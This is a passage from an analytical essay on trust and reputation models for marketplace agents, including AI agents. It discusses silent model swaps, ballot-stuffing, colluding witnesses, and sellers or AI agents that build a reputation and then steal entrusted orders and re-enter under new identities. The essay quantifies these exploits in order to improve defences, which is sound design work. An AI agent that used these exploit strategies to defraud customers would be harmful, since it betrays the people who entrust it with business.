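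The drawback of forgetting is more false alarms. For a seller that keeps succeeding 80% of the time, a record discounted at 95% has a typical error of about 0.06. A buyer with α at 1 would rate the seller below the 0.75 threshold about a fifth of the time, no matter how long they had dealt with each other. Without the discount, that would almost never happen after a thousand dealings.

Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths measured the speed of detection in a simulation of 50 agents, half of them malicious. Each agent remembered only a fixed number of recent dealings with a provider, so a memory of 20 limits the count to 20, just as a 95% discount does. They recorded how many cycles an agent took to catch up when a provider's behaviour changed. (A cycle is one round of the simulation, and a task can take several.)

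| Dealings remembered | Good provider turns bad | Bad provider turns good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 396 |
| 10 | 145 | 426 |
| 20 | 162 | 757 |
| 30 | 348 | 831 |

Agents took much longer to notice an improvement than a decline, probably because they seldom hired providers they distrusted. A shorter memory helped them notice both.

But a short memory also made agents easier to exploit. When a malicious provider failed every sixth dealing, an agent that remembered only the last five had forgotten the previous failure by the time the next one came. About 16% of dealings failed with memories of 5, 10 and 20, and the longest memory reduced this by only about 3%. A buyer might accept a seller that fails one time in six, unless the failures always fall on expensive orders.

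### When the model changes and the name does not

Discounting older experience at a steady rate suits a seller that changes gradually. An AI agent can change overnight if its operator replaces the underlying language model, and its customers may not find out. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. Only two of the nine model providers it examined publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to.

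Dated versions are not entirely stable either. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of the configuration identifier that OpenAI returns with its answers. Over two months, none of the six model names they followed was stable enough to identify a single system. Some of those changes may have been new hardware or serving software with no effect on behaviour. But updates can also change behaviour under an unchanged name, as in April 2025, when one made GPT-4o unusually agreeable for several days. Companies that host other developers' models may also serve something different from the model they offer. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services for this.

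Some model replacements change an agent's behaviour more than others. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same role description, memories and rules, then pressured them to break workplace policies. Across 5,760 runs, two of the three possible replacements changed the compliance rate significantly, by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, and the third made no measurable difference. Both effects were small, and the second was barely significant. Asking the agents would not have revealed these effects, because every model professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run.

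Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that a change of version should cancel all earlier evidence and force a new validation. That is often too drastic. If the new model's success rate typically differs from the old one's by d, the old record has an expected squared error of σ²/n + d², which makes it worth

n/(1 + nd²/σ²)

dealings with the new model. For an agent that complies 95% of the time, a difference of 3.3 points reduces 100 dealings to about 30. For one that succeeds 80% of the time, a difference of 0.1 reduces them to 14, and a difference of 0.3 to fewer than two. Only in the last case is a full reset close to right.

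The smaller count should lower α only if the witnesses have used the new model. If their reports also predate the change, both sources contain the same error d, and no choice of α can remove it. The best α does not change, but R is less reliable. The buyer then needs new evidence, such as the test tasks with known answers that Mittal recommends.

A buyer also needs to know when an agent has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect silent changes from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, return them. *AgentProv* compares which tools a model chooses to call, and detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. Both methods require direct access to the model, so a buyer that sees only finished work has to rely on the operator's honesty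 or wait for the results to change. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the same agent returns under a new name, resetting both its score and the depth of its record.

### From translation to code

If an agent has produced 100 good translations but no code, Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths would judge its coding by its average trust across all known tasks. It would then start coding with the full trust it earned as a translator. Ignoring the translations is the other extreme, and would discard any evidence they provide of general ability.

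A middle course is to count each translation as a fraction b of a coding job. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, estimate an agent's ability at a skill this way:

estimate = (n₁o₁ + b × n₂o₂)/(n₁ + b × n₂)

Here n₁ and o₁ are the number and average score of past jobs requiring the target skill, and n₂ and o₂ are the corresponding values for a related skill. The denominator can serve as the count in a weighting schedule. If b is 0.1, the 100 translations count as ten coding jobs, and α is 0.38 instead of 0.86. Xia and Wang restrict their study to work that a program can check, such as code and payments, so it doesn't cover translation.

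In the simulations, borrowing evidence between skills helped when agents differed widely, the skills were correlated and direct evidence was scarce. With one observation per agent and skill, it cut the average loss from choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage disappeared as direct evidence accumulated, and borrowing between unrelated skills made choices worse. Setting b to 0.1 was enough to get nearly all the benefit.

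Xia and Wang also analysed the results of 14 AI agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps. Choosing the best agent for each app gave a success rate of 54.2%, against 48.8% for the best single agent. But they chose and scored the agents on the same results, so the first figure could not have been lower than the second, and some of the gain may be luck. With about 24 tasks per app, chance can move a success rate by about 10 percentage points, although all agents faced the same tasks, which removes part of that error. The gain in average score was 0.041 overall, but it was larger in subsets with 9 to 12 tasks per app (0.059 to 0.089) and smaller in a harder set with about 48 (0.010). Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to differences in how strongly the skills were correlated, but luck would also produce it.

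Their evidence that borrowing is exploitable is stronger. They added an attacker with a perfect record in a note-taking app and no experience with the phone app. With n₁ at zero, b and n₂ cancel out of the formula, and the estimate for phone tasks equals the attacker's score on notes. The system sent phone tasks to the attacker, which could not do them, and the loss rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting how many easy jobs an agent can accumulate would not help, because a single successful note-taking job produces the same estimate.

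Xia and Wang stop this attack by ignoring evidence from an agent's other skills until it has attempted the target skill at least once. An attacker can get past the rule by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needs 64 perfect note-taking jobs to win the phone work. With two or more failures, 64 were not enough. A lucky success would help the attacker much more, since the estimate would go straight to 1.

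Shrinkage is another defense because it makes the amount of evidence matter again. Suppose the model blends every estimate with a neutral 0.5, with k at 16. One perfect note-taking job, which counts as 0.1 of a phone job, then raises the attacker's score to only 0.503. An honest agent with 24 phone jobs and an average of 0.9 would score 0.74. The attacker would need about 150 note-taking jobs to match it, so a limit on easy jobs would work after all. An honest newcomer with 24 perfect note-taking jobs would score 0.57, a small head start that it would not get under Xia and Wang's rule.

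## False reports and dishonest counterparties

The attacker in Xia and Wang's simulation had actually done the note-taking jobs on its record. A seller with friends or extra accounts can skip the work and use them to post false praise for itself and slander its rivals.

Gaur and Sharma present the rising individual weight partly as a defence against such ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing. If false reports shift the shared reputation S by e, the overall reputation R shifts by only (1 − α)e, which shrinks as α grows.

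### The ballot-stuffing tests

To check the argument, Gaur and Sharma followed one buyer and one seller and let the witnesses inflate their rating at five points in the relationship. They measured the damage as the percentage by which R exceeded the buyer's individual reputation for the seller.

| Purchases so far | Starting score | Price of purchase | False S | Inflation of R | Inflation with I and S held constant |
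|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 12,000 | 0.94 | 62% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 1,500 | 0.93 | 54% | 44% |
| 75 | 0.48 | 5,300 | 0.95 | 22% | 22% |
| 95 | 0.51 | 3,000 | 0.94 | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 2,700 | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

The starting score and the price differ from row to row, so the published percentages mix their effects with that of experience. The last column removes them by holding I at 0.50 and S at 0.94. Protection then improves at an even pace, whereas the published figures make it look as if little happens between 20 and 50 purchases. (For the row at 95 purchases the paper prints an R of 0.565. Its formula gives 0.544, which agrees with the 4%.)

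Both columns follow directly from the formula for R, so the exercise illustrates the argument without testing it. The same is true of the version that Sharma and colleagues ran in 2016, with attacks after 1, 20, 30, 50, 75 and 90 purchases. It used the same step of 0.01, so the impact necessarily fell as purchases accumulated. The attack after one purchase is the most worrying, because α is then 0.01 and a false report keeps 99% of its effect.

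How fast α should rise depends on how many witnesses lie. Suppose a seller succeeds half the time, liars rate it at 1, and honest witnesses rate it accurately. If a fifth of the witnesses lie, S is off by 0.1, the shrinkage constant k is 25, and the best α after 20 purchases is 0.44. If half lie, k is 4 and the best α is 0.83. If all lie, the best α is 0.95. The linear schedule sets α to 0.20 in all three cases, which is too low even when only a fifth lie. After 100 purchases it sets α to 1, which is too high if only a fifth lie, because the reports should still have a weight of 0.20.

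### A campaign that lasts

The published table gives R immediately after the witnesses lie once. Real colluders would have no reason to stop after one round. Neither paper examines a longer campaign of lies, but under the formulas it would be much worse for the buyer, because each new individual reputation starts from the previous overall one.

Suppose the buyer makes satisfactory purchases of 1,500 each and honest witnesses rate the seller at 0.44. In one run the witnesses stay honest, and in the other they report 0.94 from the 50th purchase onwards. As before, each satisfactory purchase closes 1.37% of the gap between the score and 1.

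| Past purchases (n) | α | R with honest reports | R with false reports | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

Within five purchases, the false reports have had nearly their full effect on the score. A single false round at 75 purchases would have raised R by about 0.12, but the campaign has raised it by 0.48. At 100 purchases, where the 2011 table shows no effect, the excess is still 0.42, because the buyer now ignores the liars but treats their earlier reports as its own experience. From then on, the excess halves about every 50 purchases.

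The seller can exploit that score for a long time. Suppose the penalty factor is 2 and the seller cheats on every order after the 100th purchase. Without the campaign, its score would fall below the 0.45 threshold for a reputed seller after 6 frauds. With the campaign, this takes about 90 frauds, because the penalty formula deducts less from high scores.

A buyer that kept its own record separate would get the protection that Gaur and Sharma intended. The excess would be 0.25 at 50 purchases, about 0.12 at 75 and zero at 100, no matter how long the liars had been lying.

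### Comparing reports with the buyer's own record

Raising α weakens honest and dishonest witnesses alike. A filter that removes only the liars would be better, and Gaur and colleagues designed one in 2012. They argue that filters based on the average opinion fail when the true value lies near one end of the range of reports, so they compare each report with the buyer's individual reputation instead. Let d be a witness's rating minus the buyer's. The buyer squares the differences and averages them over all N witnesses to get what statisticians call a second moment:

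m₂ = (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²)/N

It accepts a report as honest if d ≤ m₂ and discards it otherwise.

This rule compares a difference with a squared difference. Squaring makes a number between 0 and 1 smaller, so the test is far too strict. If the buyer's own figure is 0.5 and nine witnesses all say 0.6, each d is 0.1 and m₂ is 0.01, so the buyer rejects all nine. The same happens whenever the witnesses all agree on a rating above the buyer's. But if eight honest witnesses say 0.52 and a liar says 1.00, the liar's report raises m₂ to 0.028 and the eight honest reports pass.

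The rule also keeps the sign of the difference, so d is negative when a witness rates the seller below the buyer's own figure. A negative d is always less than m₂, so even a rating of 0 passes. As printed, the filter blocks moderate praise but admits any amount of bad-mouthing. The paper's worked example does not show this problem. The buyer's own figure was 0.389 and m₂ was 0.0092, so the filter could accept nothing above 0.398, but the three reports it accepted averaged 0.3875, close to the buyer's figure.

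Ignoring the sign of d and comparing it with the square root of m₂ would let the nine witnesses who say 0.6 pass, but it would also pass nine colluders who all say 0.94, since each of them is exactly as far from the buyer as the average. A tolerance that doesn't depend on the reports would avoid this. If a buyer has dealt 25 times with a seller that succeeds half the time, and witnesses are typically wrong by 0.1, the buyer should expect an honest report to differ from its own record by about 0.14. Accepting anything within twice that distance would keep the reports of 0.6 and drop those of 0.94.

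In 2016, Sharma and colleagues kept the second moment, which they describe as the largest deviation the buyer permits. They tested the filter on nine witnesses, of whom two always told the truth, two alternated between truth and lies, and five always lied. Under a rival scheme that compared each report with the average of all reports, the two honest witnesses lost the most reputation as advisors and the liars gained reputation. Under the filter based on the buyer's own experience, the honest witnesses gained reputation steadily after the first few transactions, and the liars eventually fell below the threshold for consultation.

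That is an advantage over majority voting, and Chard and colleagues' Cairn service lacks it. But the test can't show whether the 2012 formula needed the square root it omits, because the omission has no visible effect when many witnesses lie. If five of nine witnesses say 0.94, the honest four say 0.6 and the buyer's own figure is 0.5, m₂ is 0.11, and the honest reports pass even without the square root. The flaw appears when nearly everyone is honest, which is presumably more common.

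### The first purchase

Neither defence works when the buyer has never dealt with the seller. In that case α is 0, so R equals S, and the buyer has no record to use for filtering the reports.

For this case, Sharma and colleagues have the buyer measure how far each report lies from the mean of all the reports, even though this method had failed in their own comparison. Suppose five colluders report 0.94 and four honest witnesses report 0.44. The mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The colluders are 0.22 from the mean and the honest witnesses are 0.28 from it, so a filter set at one standard deviation keeps the five false reports and discards the four honest ones. Whenever the reports take only two values, such a filter keeps the more common one.

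The mistake can then perpetuate itself. R starts at 0.94, and the individual reputation after the first purchase starts from R. Even if the seller cheats on that purchase, the score falls by less than 0.002 at a price of 1,500. The next time the buyer filters the reports, it compares them with a score of about 0.94 that it treats as its own experience, so the honest witnesses appear to be lying. In the 2016 test, the honest witnesses recovered after a few transactions, presumably because the buyer's starting record had not come from the liars.

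Bad-mouthing at first contact is harder still to undo. If slanderers put an honest seller at 0.10, one good sale leaves its R at about 0.10, because α has risen to 0.01 at most. In the 2011 model, a buyer never returns to a seller whose R is below 0.15. The argument for a rising weight depends on continued purchases, through which experience eventually corrects the lie, but here the lie prevents those purchases.

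Sharma and colleagues add one safeguard for early dealings. The buyer raises both its thresholds for a large purchase and uses the strictest setting when it has no experience of the seller. This stops a newcomer with middling reports from winning a big order, but it does little against a rating of 0.94 that colluders made up, and it makes the bad-mouthed seller's position worse.

### Learning which witnesses to believe

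A buyer that has never dealt with a seller may still know how reliable the witnesses reporting on that seller are. In *Sharing Models of Sellers amongst Buying Agents in Electronic Marketplaces*, Regan, Tran and Cohen have the buyer keep a reputation from −1 to 1 for each witness, raising it when a purchase turns out as the witness predicted and lowering it when it doesn't. The buyer also asks witnesses about sellers it already knows, to learn whether a witness is consistently harsher or more generous than the buyer.

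In their example, a buyer chooses between two sellers it has never dealt with, one of which has always been honest while the other has lied to customers. Averaging the reports of four witnesses gives the honest seller −0.34 and the dishonest one 0.13. Two of the witnesses rate everyone about 1 too low, which the buyer knows from their ratings of familiar sellers, so it adds 1 to their reports. It ignores a witness whose own reputation is below 0.2, who is in fact lying. Finally, it drops any rating more than one standard deviation from the rest, which removes the report of a truthful witness who had been lucky with the dishonest seller. The honest seller's rating is then 0.30 and the dishonest one's is −0.25, so the buyer picks the honest seller.

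This closes the gap for a buyer that is new to a seller, provided it has dealt with some of the same sellers as its witnesses. It doesn't help a buyer that is new to the whole market. The final step again relies on the majority, so it would have removed the honest reports if most of the trusted witnesses had told the same lie.

A single purchase is a noisy test of a witness's honesty. An honest witness who recommends a seller with an 80% success rate looks wrong one time in five, and a liar who recommends a seller with a 50% success rate looks right half the time. After twenty purchases the difference is easier to see, because the honest witness will have been right about 16 times and the liar about 10. Wang, Hang and Singh reduce the noise by comparing a report with the evidence the buyer later collects, and a witness loses more trust for a confident report that proves wrong than for a tentative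 one. Zhang and Cohen also reduce it by pooling comparisons over many sellers.

Gaur and colleagues also weight witnesses by their past reports, but the weights differ too little between good witnesses and useless ones. A witness's weight rises with the number and percentage of its reports that the buyer judged honest. With the constants in their example, a witness with nine honest reports out of 10 gets a weight of 0.42. One with 10 honest reports out of 20 would get 0.27, about two thirds as much, although a witness that lies half the time is close to worthless.

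A patient colluder can also build up trust by telling the truth about sellers it doesn't care about, which takes almost no sacrifice, and then use that trust to lie. A new witness in this model starts at 0, and about 130 honest reports on purchases of 1,800 would raise it to 0.90. The penalty for a lie has the same fault as the penalty for sellers: it is proportional to the distance from 1. The witness could therefore tell about 70 lies before falling below the threshold of 0.38. Regan and colleagues use the same kind of penalty for witnesses with positive reputations, and they treat every witness as honest until there is evidence of deception. They acknowledge that a highly reputed witness who lies about one seller can do a lot of damage.

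A better penalty would increase with the witness's reputation. Comparing reports on purchases of similar importance would also help prevent a witness from building a reputation with reports on pens and then using it to sell an engine.

### Sellers that know how the score works

Kerr and Cohen (2009) argued in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* that designers had been testing their models against the wrong opponents, typically sellers that cheat at random. They wrote sellers that tried to beat published models using only sequences of honest and dishonest sales, and these sellers cheated profitably. They also found two techniques that nobody had described before. Zhang (2013) says in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* that designers also report that their models handle false ratings very well, but that the models are vulnerable to more intelligent attacks.

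If the schedule depends only on n, such a seller can work out exactly when to start cheating, because it can also count the purchases. Under the linear schedule, the best time to start cheating a regular customer is after the 100th purchase, when warnings from others no longer affect that customer's trust. A seller with ten customers at that stage could cheat all ten, and each would have to discover it from its own purchases. In the example of a seller that turns bad after 100 good dealings, that took 34 bad purchases.

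Gaur and Sharma draw the opposite conclusion about reputation lag, their term for the time between a seller starting to cheat and other buyers hearing of it. They argue that the rising weight on direct experience reduces the lag, since an experienced buyer no longer waits for shared reputation. This does reduce the time it takes to compute the score. But a buyer that ignores everyone else's warnings has the longest possible lag, because it learns of the cheating only when the seller cheats it too.

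They also discuss the seller that cheats once on a large scale and leaves. They consider this strategy unattractive because reputation takes so long to earn, "unless transaction value is very high". That exception deserves more attention, since a good reputation brings in the very large orders.

### When a good reputation is worth stealing with

*Tempting the Agent* analyzes the economics of that decision for AI agents whose operators nobody can identify. Customers decide how much business to entrust to an agent based on its score and the depth of the record behind it, which together make up its reputation. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes what customers have entrusted to it and starts again with little or no reputation. A better reputation gives the agent more future income to lose by cheating, but also more money to take.

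Whether larger orders make theft or honesty more profitable depends on how long the agent expects to stay in business. Suppose its reputation changes slowly, and it earns 5% of each order but could steal the whole of one. If every order has a 10% chance of being the last, the expected fees from staying honest are worth half an order. Theft is then worth twice as much, and its advantage grows with the size of the orders. If the chance is 1%, the expected fees are worth five orders. The break-even point is 5%, or about 20 expected orders.

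This calculation leaves out what the agent can earn under a new name, and those earnings make theft more attractive. Even an agent that expects to trade forever would gain by stealing if it could rebuild its business to its old level quickly enough. At a 5% fee, theft brings in 19 orders' worth of fees more than honest work on the same order, so the agent profits if rebuilding costs less than that.

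Starting newcomers with the lowest score is one way to make rebuilding a reputation slow. When Sharma and colleagues simulated a seller that left with a score of 0.224 and returned under a new identity, it needed 39 transactions to regain that score. (They write that the change of name was "beneficial" to the seller, but their argument requires the reverse.) In two older models, where scores run from −1 to 1 and newcomers start at 0, sellers that left with −0.07 and −0.09 improved their scores by returning under new identities. The low start therefore deters sellers with a poor record. Whether 39 transactions would deter a thief depends on its profit margin. A seller that makes 2% on each order gains 49 orders' worth of profit from one theft, which is more than it would lose by earning nothing on those 39 transactions.

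The low start is also easy to get around when anyone can freely create new identities. In the 2011 model it lasts only until other buyers have rated the seller, because a buyer meeting the seller for the first time then uses those ratings. One operator can run both the new seller and the buyers that praise it, so ballot stuffing can undo the penalty for re-entry. *Tempting the Agent* notes that easily created identities invite this kind of manipulation but leaves it out of the model.

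An agent's incentive to cheat also depends on what happens if it keeps its name. *Tempting the Agent* compares an agent that has to start again from nothing with one that carries on under its old name after a bad review. Other things equal, cheating is more attractive in the second case, because most of the record survives. The e-market model is an extreme example, since a highly rated seller loses so little by cheating that it has no reason to change its name.

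Customers can also require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. At a 5% fee, the deposit has to cover most of the order to remove the immediate gain from theft without relying on reputation. If tying up money costs the agent 2% of the amount, the formula in *Tempting the Agent* gives a deposit of about 97% of the business entrusted to it, and the cost of that deposit would take up almost two fifths of the agent's fees. A smaller deposit can be enough for an agent that also has a valuable reputation to lose, which a newcomer does not have.

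For newcomers, buyers can limit the size of early orders instead, but the limit has to rise slowly to deter theft. The rule from the previous section lets each order be at most twice the largest one that went well. Starting from 100, an agent could complete seven honest orders worth 12,700 in total, earn 635 in fees, and then steal the eighth order, worth 10,000. It would make 10,635 from eight orders, while an established agent that handled eight orders of 10,000 honestly would earn 4,000. If the agent can then return under a new name, theft pays better than honest work under this rule. If the limit rose in equal steps instead, it would take 38 honest orders before the first full-sized one for theft to stop paying, and more if the fee were lower.

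The doubling rule still keeps each buyer's loss in proportion to the business already done, which may be all a buyer cares about. Deterring theft requires buyers to act together, because an agent that quickly gains one buyer's trust can steal from that buyer. A newcomer also can't easily carry an honest record from one buyer to the next, except through shared reports, which colluders can fake.

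## Who sets the schedule: experts, data or the agent itself

Every schedule needs at least one number that its formula doesn't determine. In most designs, a person chooses it before the first purchase, and the knowledge they need to do so depends on the schedule.

| Schedule | What the expert chooses | Can knowledge of the market supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Step size | No |
| Threshold on dealings | Number of dealings, N | Roughly, if the trade has a usual idea of knowing a seller well |
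| Threshold on error or confidence | Acceptable error and confidence level | No, these are preferences |
| FIRE | A coefficient for each source | Partly, as a ranking of the sources |
| n/(n + k) | k, or its two parts, σ² and m | Yes |

Someone who has bought machine tools for twenty years probably knows how often deliveries go wrong and how far off ratings in the trade tend to be. The first gives σ², the variance of a single dealing, and the second gives m, the mean squared error of the reports. The same buyer has never observed a step size, and an acceptable error reflects only the buyer's caution, not anything about the witnesses.

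### What experts can add

A new market has no past transactions to learn from, so an expert has to set the initial weights by judgement. An expert may also know things that will not show up in the records for months, for example that sellers' relatives write most of the ratings on a certain site.

Experts also know what mistakes cost. Most of that knowledge should go into setting the threshold for R, because the α that minimizes squared error does not depend on the cost of an error. Costs matter more when the buyer has to pay for reports. Fullam (2007), in *Adaptive trust modeling in multi-agent systems*, developed an algorithm that compares the price of trust information with its value to the buyer, so that the buyer buys only information worth its price.

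Expert choice also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. If an agent loses money on a bad order, its owner can look up the written setting and ask whoever chose it why. An agent that adjusts its own weighting after every dealing would have to log each change to allow the same inquiry.

But the papers give experts very little help in choosing a step size or a number of dealings. In *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, a thesis that extends the FIRE model, Huynh (2006) concedes that choosing FIRE's parameters well takes a good understanding of both the application and the model. A domain expert usually understands only the application.

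These designs also don't include checking the setting against results. If a step of 0.01 is five times too small, the buyer's estimates stay worse than they need to be, and nobody finds out. The buyer must also use the same step for cables and used machines. Some current systems still use hand-set balances, including Johnson's *Deliberative Curation*.

### Asking about errors instead of weights

People will readily state a weight, but it may have little to do with the evidence. In the user study for *Explaining reputation assessments*, 30 students weighted their own experience of delivery firms against other students' ratings, giving their own experience an average of 0.635. They chose these weights before rating any firm, and each then rated 15 simulated deliveries from a pool of ten firms. As an α for a record of one or two deliveries, 0.635 would be right only if k were about 1 or less.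 For a firm that succeeds 80% of the time, that would mean the other students' combined ratings were typically wrong by about 0.4 or more.

A better question for an expert is how wrong the reports usually are. If the expert answers 0.1 and adds that a typical seller succeeds 80% of the time, k is 16, as in the earlier examples, and the schedule is again n/(n + 16).

The same answer can set the step of a linear schedule. The line should give both sources equal weight after k dealings, so

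step = 1/(2k) = m/(2σ²)

which is 0.031 here. This line stays close to the best weight for the first 16 dealings. It reaches 1 after 32, when the best weight is only 0.67, and dropping the reports at that point makes the expected squared error half as large again. A designer who wants a straight line should therefore stop it somewhere short of 1.

The calculation also works in reverse, turning a published setting into a claim an expert can judge. The last column of the table assumes a seller who succeeds 80% of the time.

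| Published setting | Dealings at which both sources count equally | Implied typical error of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gaur and Sharma, step of 0.01 | 50 | 0.06 |
| Zhang and Cohen's experiments, N of about 13 | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| Sabater's plotted curve, close relationship at 10 | 3.3 | 0.22 |

An expert who doubts that ratings are usually within 0.06 of the truth should choose a step larger than 0.01.

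The wording of the question affects the answer. Most people who say "usually out by 0.1" mean the average size of the error, but m is the average squared error, which gives large errors more influence. If the errors follow a bell curve and their average size is 0.1, m is about 0.016 and k is 10. The expert should also say whether the errors tend to go in one direction. If ratings run 0.1 too high, the buyer can subtract 0.1 from S, and only the remaining errors should count towards m.

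### Replacing the guess with data

Once a buyer has dealt with several sellers, it can check the expert's answer against its own records. If the errors in I and S are independent, the average squared gap between them across sellers is m + σ²/n. Suppose the buyer has had ten dealings with each seller and the average squared gap is 0.026. If σ² is 0.16, chance in the buyer's records accounts for 0.016 of this, which leaves 0.01 for m and again gives a k of 16.

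This estimate needs many sellers. With only ten, the estimate of m can easily be negative, which would make k meaningless. With 30, the one-standard-error range for k is about 10 to 48, and with 100 it is about 12 to 25. A marketplace that pools its buyers' records could collect enough data quickly, but a single buyer with twenty purchases has too little.

The buyer can combine the expert's guess with the data by treating the expert's value of m as if it came from, say, 30 sellers and averaging it with the data as they arrive. Huynh's FIRE model does something similar with its tolerance, which is how far a report may differ from the buyer's own experience before the buyer treats the report's source as a liar. The right tolerance depends on how erratic sellers are, so FIRE measures how much each seller's results vary and moves the tolerance from the designer's value to the average variation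 observed as the buyer meets more sellers.

In Huynh's test, a fixed tolerance of 0.5 classified reports best while service was steady and worst once it became erratic. A fixed tolerance of 1.0 was worst while service was steady and best once it became erratic. The adaptive tolerance was at least comparable to whichever fixed tolerance was better at the time.

### Learning which source to favour

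An agent can also learn from results which source to rely on, without estimating σ² or m. Fullam and Barber (2007), in *Dynamically Learning Sources of Trust Information*, used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the reward from each option and updates the estimate after each attempt. Their agent used its earnings from each transaction to learn both whether to trust a counterparty and whether to favour experience or reputation.

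They varied how well counterparties behaved on average (5, 8, 12 or 15, with a standard deviation of 10) and how accurate the reports were (errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 10). If a report is the counterparty's true average plus such an error, k for a single report is 10,000 with the smaller errors and 1 with the larger. The more accurate reports are therefore better than any record a buyer could realistically build, while the less accurate ones are no better than a single dealing. Most real markets presumably lie in between, where the choice is harder.

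Fullam's dissertation, completed later the same year, reports that an adaptive combination of direct experience and reputation assessed counterparties more accurately than either source alone. Lygizou and Kalles (2024), in *Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions*, extend the idea to choosing between whole trust models as conditions change.

The adaptive version of FIRE in Huynh's thesis learns from prediction errors instead of earnings. Before each dealing, every source of information gives a prediction on a scale from −1 to 1. Afterwards the agent calculates

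accuracy = 1 − |outcome − prediction|

for each source and averages the results, with recent dealings counting for more. The source's coefficient W then moves part of the way towards that average:

W_new = qW_old + (1 − q) × max(0, average accuracy)

The constant q, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the coefficient changes. If witnesses predicted 0.6 and the outcome was 0.2, their accuracy was 0.6. Each interaction tests every source at once, which is more efficient than trying one source at a time and observing the resulting reward.

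The rule distinguishes too little between good and bad sources. A source with an average error of 0.3 ends up with a coefficient of 0.7, and one with an average error of 0.6 ends up with 0.4. If those errors came entirely from the sources, the first should have four times the weight of the second, because the best weights are inversely proportional to squared error. Each source also has a single coefficient for all sellers, so the weight on direct experience rises with the number of dealings only because FIRE multiplies the coefficient by a separate reliability measure.

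Huynh tested the rule on two sources, witness reports and sellers' references. For the first 60 rounds, every witness report was false and every reference was honest. The two sources then switched roles every 60 rounds. One group of buyers started with both coefficients at 0.5 and adjusted them by learning, while the other kept both at 0.5. Both groups could also filter out individual liars.

The learned coefficient for witness reports was low at first and rose to nearly 0.9 after the witnesses became honest. The coefficient for references fell more slowly, because sellers kept presenting old, honest references for a while. Learners did better than the fixed group in most interactions, though not in the first five rounds or just after the first swap. The results were similar when the coefficients started at random values and when honesty changed gradually.

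This is good evidence that an agent can notice when one of two sources becomes unreliable. It provides little evidence about how α should change, because Huynh switched off the buyers' own experience for the test. The differences between sources were also extreme, and Huynh calls the sudden swap a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Suppose a buyer has dealt five times with each of many sellers who perform well 80% of the time, and witnesses' reports are typically off by 0.1. The reports are then clearly more accurate than the buyer's own records, with a mean squared error of 0.010 against 0.032. But each new outcome is either good or bad, partly by chance, and this hides most of the difference. The buyer would need to compare about 240 predictions with outcomes before the reports' advantage reached two standard errors. Few buyers in Taylor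 and colleagues' simulated market stayed nearly that long.

The buyer also learns nothing when false reports keep it away from an honest seller. An expert's starting value matters most in these cases, and an occasional small order from a badly rated seller would provide some of the missing evidence.

### How the weight affects behaviour

So far the best weight has been the one that gives the most accurate estimate. But counterparties may behave differently depending on whether others will hear what they did. In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee, Hilbe and Nowak (2021) studied when each source of information can sustain cooperation.

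In this model, two randomly chosen members of a group meet, and each can help the other, at a cost c to itself, by giving it a larger benefit b. Each player labels every other player good or bad and helps only the good ones. A player always considers its own dealings with another player when updating that player's label, and considers each dealing it sees between that player and a third party with probability λ, called receptivity. At λ = 0 it uses only its own experience, and at λ = 1 every dealing counts equally, so receptivity is not quite 1 − α. In a group of 50, only about one in 49 of a player's dealings is with any particular other player, so direct experience has very little influence at λ = 1.

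Let δ be the probability that two players who have just met will meet again. Cooperation based on direct experience can be stable only if

δ ≥ c/b

If g is the size of the group and u is the chance of misreading someone else's dealing, cooperation based on all dealings requires

δ ≥ c/[b + (g − 2)((1 − 2u)b − c)]

as long as the denominator is positive. With 50 players, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.8, direct experience works only if the chance of meeting again is at least 56%. If players misread 10% of other people's dealings, using all the information works with a chance of only 4%. Once they misread more than about 23%, it doesn't work at all, however often they meet.

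Schmid and colleagues also let strategies evolve, with players copying successful strategies and sometimes trying random ones. Most players stopped cooperating when they met rarely and information was poor. When information was good and they met an intermediate number of times, they came to rely on others' dealings. They relied on their own experience when they met often and information was noisy. This agrees with the formula for α, which puts more weight on direct experience when the buyer has had more dealings and the reports are less reliable.

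The two analyses reach different conclusions about mixing direct experience with reputation because they address different problems. The first concerns judging a seller whose behaviour is taken as given, and it finds that a blend of two independent sources gives a more accurate estimate than either alone. The second concerns giving players a reason to behave well, and in that setting an intermediate receptivity never made stable cooperation possible where both extremes failed.

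This gives a marketplace a reason to keep some weight on reports even when experienced buyers no longer need them. If every buyer relied only on its own record, a seller that met each buyer once could cheat them all without losing any future business. One buyer's choice of weights has little effect on the seller's incentive to cheat, but a market-wide default could change it substantially. The argument assumes that reports are fairly honest. Players in the model watch one another's dealings directly, and the paper acknowledges that false gossip would further limit when reputation can work.

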